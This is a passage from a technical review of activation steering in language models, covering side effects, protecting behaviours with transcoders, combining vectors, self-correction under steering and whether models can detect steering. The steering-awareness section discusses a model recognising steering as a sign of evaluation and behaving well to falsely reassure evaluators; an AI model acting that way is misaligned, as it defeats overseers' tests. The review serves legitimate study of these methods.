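IDS steers every layer where its vector separates the two kinds of example well enough, which may explain part of its lead. On the smaller Gemma model, CAA's strength was set to 1 but averaged only 0.08 over all layers and tokens, so CAA probably acted in few places. IDS averaged 0.12 to 0.33.

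Staying within the normal range doesn't guarantee a good result. When Vogels and colleagues used IDS to make models more accurate on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the larger Qwen model lost about half its correct answers. IDS always pushes as far as the limit allows, so a developer who wants only slightly more of a behaviour would have to lower the limit.

A vector from an unsupervised search comes with the length R used in the search, but without examples of the behaviour. A developer could generate examples by steering at a hand-picked strength, but the "normal" range calculated from them would describe steered activations.

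### Side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion weights. It covers up to 500 concepts, with 72 pairs of training answers for each. Methods that act at a single layer use layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one.

One of its 15 measures scores how clearly an answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven others cover side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure how well the effect transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

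The overall side effect is the average loss on the eleven measures, each as a share of its range:

D = (1/11) · Σⱼ (unsteeredⱼ − steeredⱼ) / rangeⱼ

For measures where a higher value is worse, an increase counts as a loss. If fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, its loss is 0.2. If nothing else changes, D is about 0.018.

No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than an instruction written by a language model without also having a larger overall side effect. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, PSR, trains a vector with a variable strength to imitate an instruction. Applied at every layer, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with overall side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For the smaller model, a separate test of 50 concepts gave these results in English, with all changes on a scale from 0 to 2:

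| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| PSR at layer 20 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Average-difference vector at layer 20 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The average-difference vector reduces fluency almost as much as it increases expression of the concept. Most methods expressed the concept about as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods lost more relevance in those languages.

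The result for the written instruction doesn't depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no other method had both a stronger effect and a smaller side effect than the instruction. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, the share fell to 89–92%. But the instruction has no strength setting, so a developer who needs a stronger effect may still prefer a vector. The comparison may also favour prompting, because the concepts came from sparse autoencoder features, as in AxBench.

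Some weak pushes improved the model's performance on unrelated tasks. On the knowledge test, reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vector's direction and not merely on disturbing the model slightly.

#### Protecting a behaviour in advance

Steering a model towards a harmless trait can make it much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, used CAA to make models more willing to accept correction. In the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 77% to 80%, but the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 11% to 46%.

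Their remedy, supervised transcoder replacement (STR), replaces the MLP at the steering layer with a transcoder, a wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. (Mack's deep causal transcoder imitates a whole slice of layers, while this one replaces a single MLP.) The idea is that separate units will make it easier to change one behaviour without disturbing another. The researchers train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector and add up three losses:

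1. With the vector on, the model should show the wanted behaviour.
2. With the vector on, its answers to harmful requests should stay close to the original model's.
3. With the vector off, all its answers should stay close to the original model's.

They then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and make a new vector with CAA or another method. The table shows their CAA results on harmful requests from three datasets that they hadn't used in training. The last two columns give the rise in corrigibility, in percentage points, from turning the vector on.

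| Model | Layer | Compliance, unsteered | Compliance, CAA | Compliance, CAA with STR | Rise, CAA | Rise, CAA with STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 11.4% | 45.9% | 14.5% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 17.2% | 25.8% | 14.4% | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 | 10.9% | 32.8% | 12.3% | 8.3 | 5.9 |

STR removes most or all of the increase in harmful compliance, but it also weakens the vector's effect, which may account for some of the protection. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because STR cut the rise in harmful compliance to about a tenth or less of its former size, while the vector's effect on corrigibility stayed at about a third or more. Yu and colleagues report similar final levels of corrigibility with and without STR, but this is partly because the new transcoder makes the model more corrigible even with the vector off.

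STR also requires the developer to train and replace part of the network, and avoiding this is one of steering's main attractions. STR protects only the behaviours that the developer thought to include in the training.

### Combining vectors

If two vectors point in partly the same direction, adding both at the source layer pushes the activations too far along each one. For example, suppose (1, 0) is a vector for formality and (0.6, 0.8) is one for politeness. Adding both at strength 1 pushes the activations by 1.6 along each direction, 60% more than intended. Reducing both strengths to 0.625 brings the push along each direction back to 1, because 0.625 · (1 + 0.6) = 1.

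Vectors at right angles don't overlap, but later layers can still make them interfere. Suppose a later unit computes

max(0, x + y − 1.5)

Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves its output at zero, but adding both raises it to 0.5. The model may then do something that neither vector causes by itself. For small pushes, the interaction at each target-layer activation is approximately

Δ(v₁ + v₂) − Δ(v₁) − Δ(v₂) ≈ v₁ᵀ·H·v₂

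where H is the Hessian for that activation. A linear slice has no such interaction. But a threshold like the one above can cause interference even where H is zero, so checking very small pushes isn't enough.

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as being funny or being serious. They used nine chat models with 2 to 14 billion weights and steered at every layer. Each vector has a gate that computes its strength from the current activations, as in CLAS, the method of Hsu and colleagues, so the gate can respond to changes the other vector has already caused.

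The score is the harmonic mean of the grades for language, behaviour and, where needed, relevance.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.4% |
| Two vectors at fixed strengths (CAA) | 49.6% |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8% |
| Second gate trained while the first is on | 78.3% |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5% |

Training the gates jointly works better than training them separately, and training only the second gate with the other vector on gives about three quarters of that improvement. This suggests that a gate has to learn to work with the other vector. However, some of the improvement may come from better examples, because only joint training used answers that combined the language with the behaviour.

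Combining vectors also lowers accuracy on general-knowledge benchmarks. Across four of them, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one fixed-strength vector and 41.6% with two. Jointly trained gates limited the drop, with averages of 63.9% for two gates and 61.2% for three.

Gurgurov and colleagues retrain the gates for each combination of behaviours, which is a disadvantage because 20 behaviours make 190 possible pairs. The separate gates don't need this retraining, but on average they did worse than a written instruction.

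### When a model recovers from the push

Sometimes a steered model goes off topic, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to the question while the steering vector is still being applied. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing standing, sitting and lying positions, because the vector represented body positions. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, and its grade rose from 0 to 75.

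Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of its steered answers, and 3.8% of all its steered answers contained a better second attempt. In each of four smaller Llama and Gemma models, fewer than 1% of steered answers contained a better second attempt. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. These figures leave out cases where a model returned to the topic without saying so.

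Reading off-topic text in its own answer is apparently enough to make the model restart, even if it can't detect the steering vector. An unsteered Llama restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases when given the beginning of an off-topic answer, while the steered model restarted in only 2–3% in a matched test. The vector also makes the correction harder, since about 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

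It is less clear how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers graded the text that followed the correction in 447 successful recoveries, and it scored 54.5 for relevance. The steered model scored 30.4 when it instead continued from an equally long on-topic text, and 8.7 with no previous text. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether the rest comes from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. But the comparison favours the model's own corrections, because the researchers included only answers that improved.

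A developer can easily make recoveries more common. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the rate of successful recoveries to 14.8%. Preventing recoveries is harder. Setting 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to randomly chosen similar features didn't lower it.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to correct its effect. They moved the source layer in Llama-3.3-70B from 50 to 33 because the results looked better there, but they didn't test this explanation. In Gemma-2-27B, they steered at layers 22 and 34 and found more recoveries at layer 22, though the rate was still below 1%. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B earlier than the other models, at 41% of its depth compared with 48–62%. If their suggestion is right,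 some of the apparent difference between the models comes from the choice of layer. But if models restart in response to text they have already generated, the number of layers after the steered one may matter less.

### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

Models can learn to detect when they are being steered, though tests that use steering usually assume that the model can't tell. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. On concepts that weren't in the training data, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and had no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1%.

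A model's ability to detect steering could matter most in tests that use steering to make the model behave as if nobody were evaluating it. The model could behave well because it takes steering as a sign of a test, which would falsely reassure the evaluators. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to report steering, not to exploit it. Their results show that this kind of deception is possible, but not that any current model does it.

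The trained models detected vectors similar to the average-difference vectors from their training, but almost never random ones. An unsupervised vector may point in a quite different direction from those used in training, so we can't predict from these results whether a model would detect it.

Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. In one test, the researchers steered five models towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question. After being fine-tuned to detect vectors, all five gave that answer more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models write gibberish, which didn't count as the wrong answer, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent. The fine-tuning also cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics from 83% to 13%, so the models may have become easier to steer because of such damage rather than because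 they could detect vectors.

Most of these experiments added the vector about two thirds of the way through the model, at the last token of the prompt. In the only test that compared depths, detection was worse when the vector was added earlier, even though more layers could then turn it into a signal. With vectors added a quarter of the way through, Llama-3-8B detected 35%, and Gemma-2-9B reported a vector even when there wasn't one. At two thirds, they detected 88% and 95% respectively. But the same Llama model detected only 43% at almost that depth in the main experiment, so the results are too inconsistent to show that early steering is generally hard to detect.

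### Is an early push harder to control?

There are good reasons to expect a change made in an early layer to be harder to control precisely than one made later, but there are hardly any direct measurements. One problem is choosing its strength, because the layers that follow may amplify the same change by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose each layer enlarges it by 4% on one prompt and 6% on another. After 10 layers, the change has grown to 1.5 times its original size on the first prompt and 1.8 times on the second. After 32 layers, it has grown to 3.5 and 6.5 times, so a single strength is much less likely to suit both prompts. Real layers don't amplify every change at a steady rate, and some shrink it, but small differences can still build up.

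Ayyub's corrigibility experiment compared vectors at layers 7 and 22, but the vectors probably weren't equally strong in relative terms, so the experiment can't settle this.

Steering at an early layer could also have side effects that spread further, since it could affect every later layer that uses the same direction for something else. The best direct evidence is that Ayyub's arithmetic vector at layer 7 made the model worse at hard word problems, which shows that early steering can do damage but not that it does more than late steering. The large rise in harmful compliance that Yu and colleagues measured came from vectors about halfway through the network.

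Two vectors added at an early layer have more opportunities to interact than two added later, because more non-linear layers follow. This argument is entirely theoretical, as nobody appears to have added two unsupervised vectors at an early layer and measured whether their effects simply add up.

A single early vector also can't adjust to what happens in later layers. IDS and jointly trained gates compute a new strength at each layer they steer, so they can push less if the behaviour is already strong enough. Gurgurov and colleagues steered at every layer partly because later layers can compensate for changes made earlier. A developer who needs precise control would probably do better with several small adjustments than with one early push. An auditor searching for unknown behaviours can tolerate much less precision, as long as the steered text stays readable.
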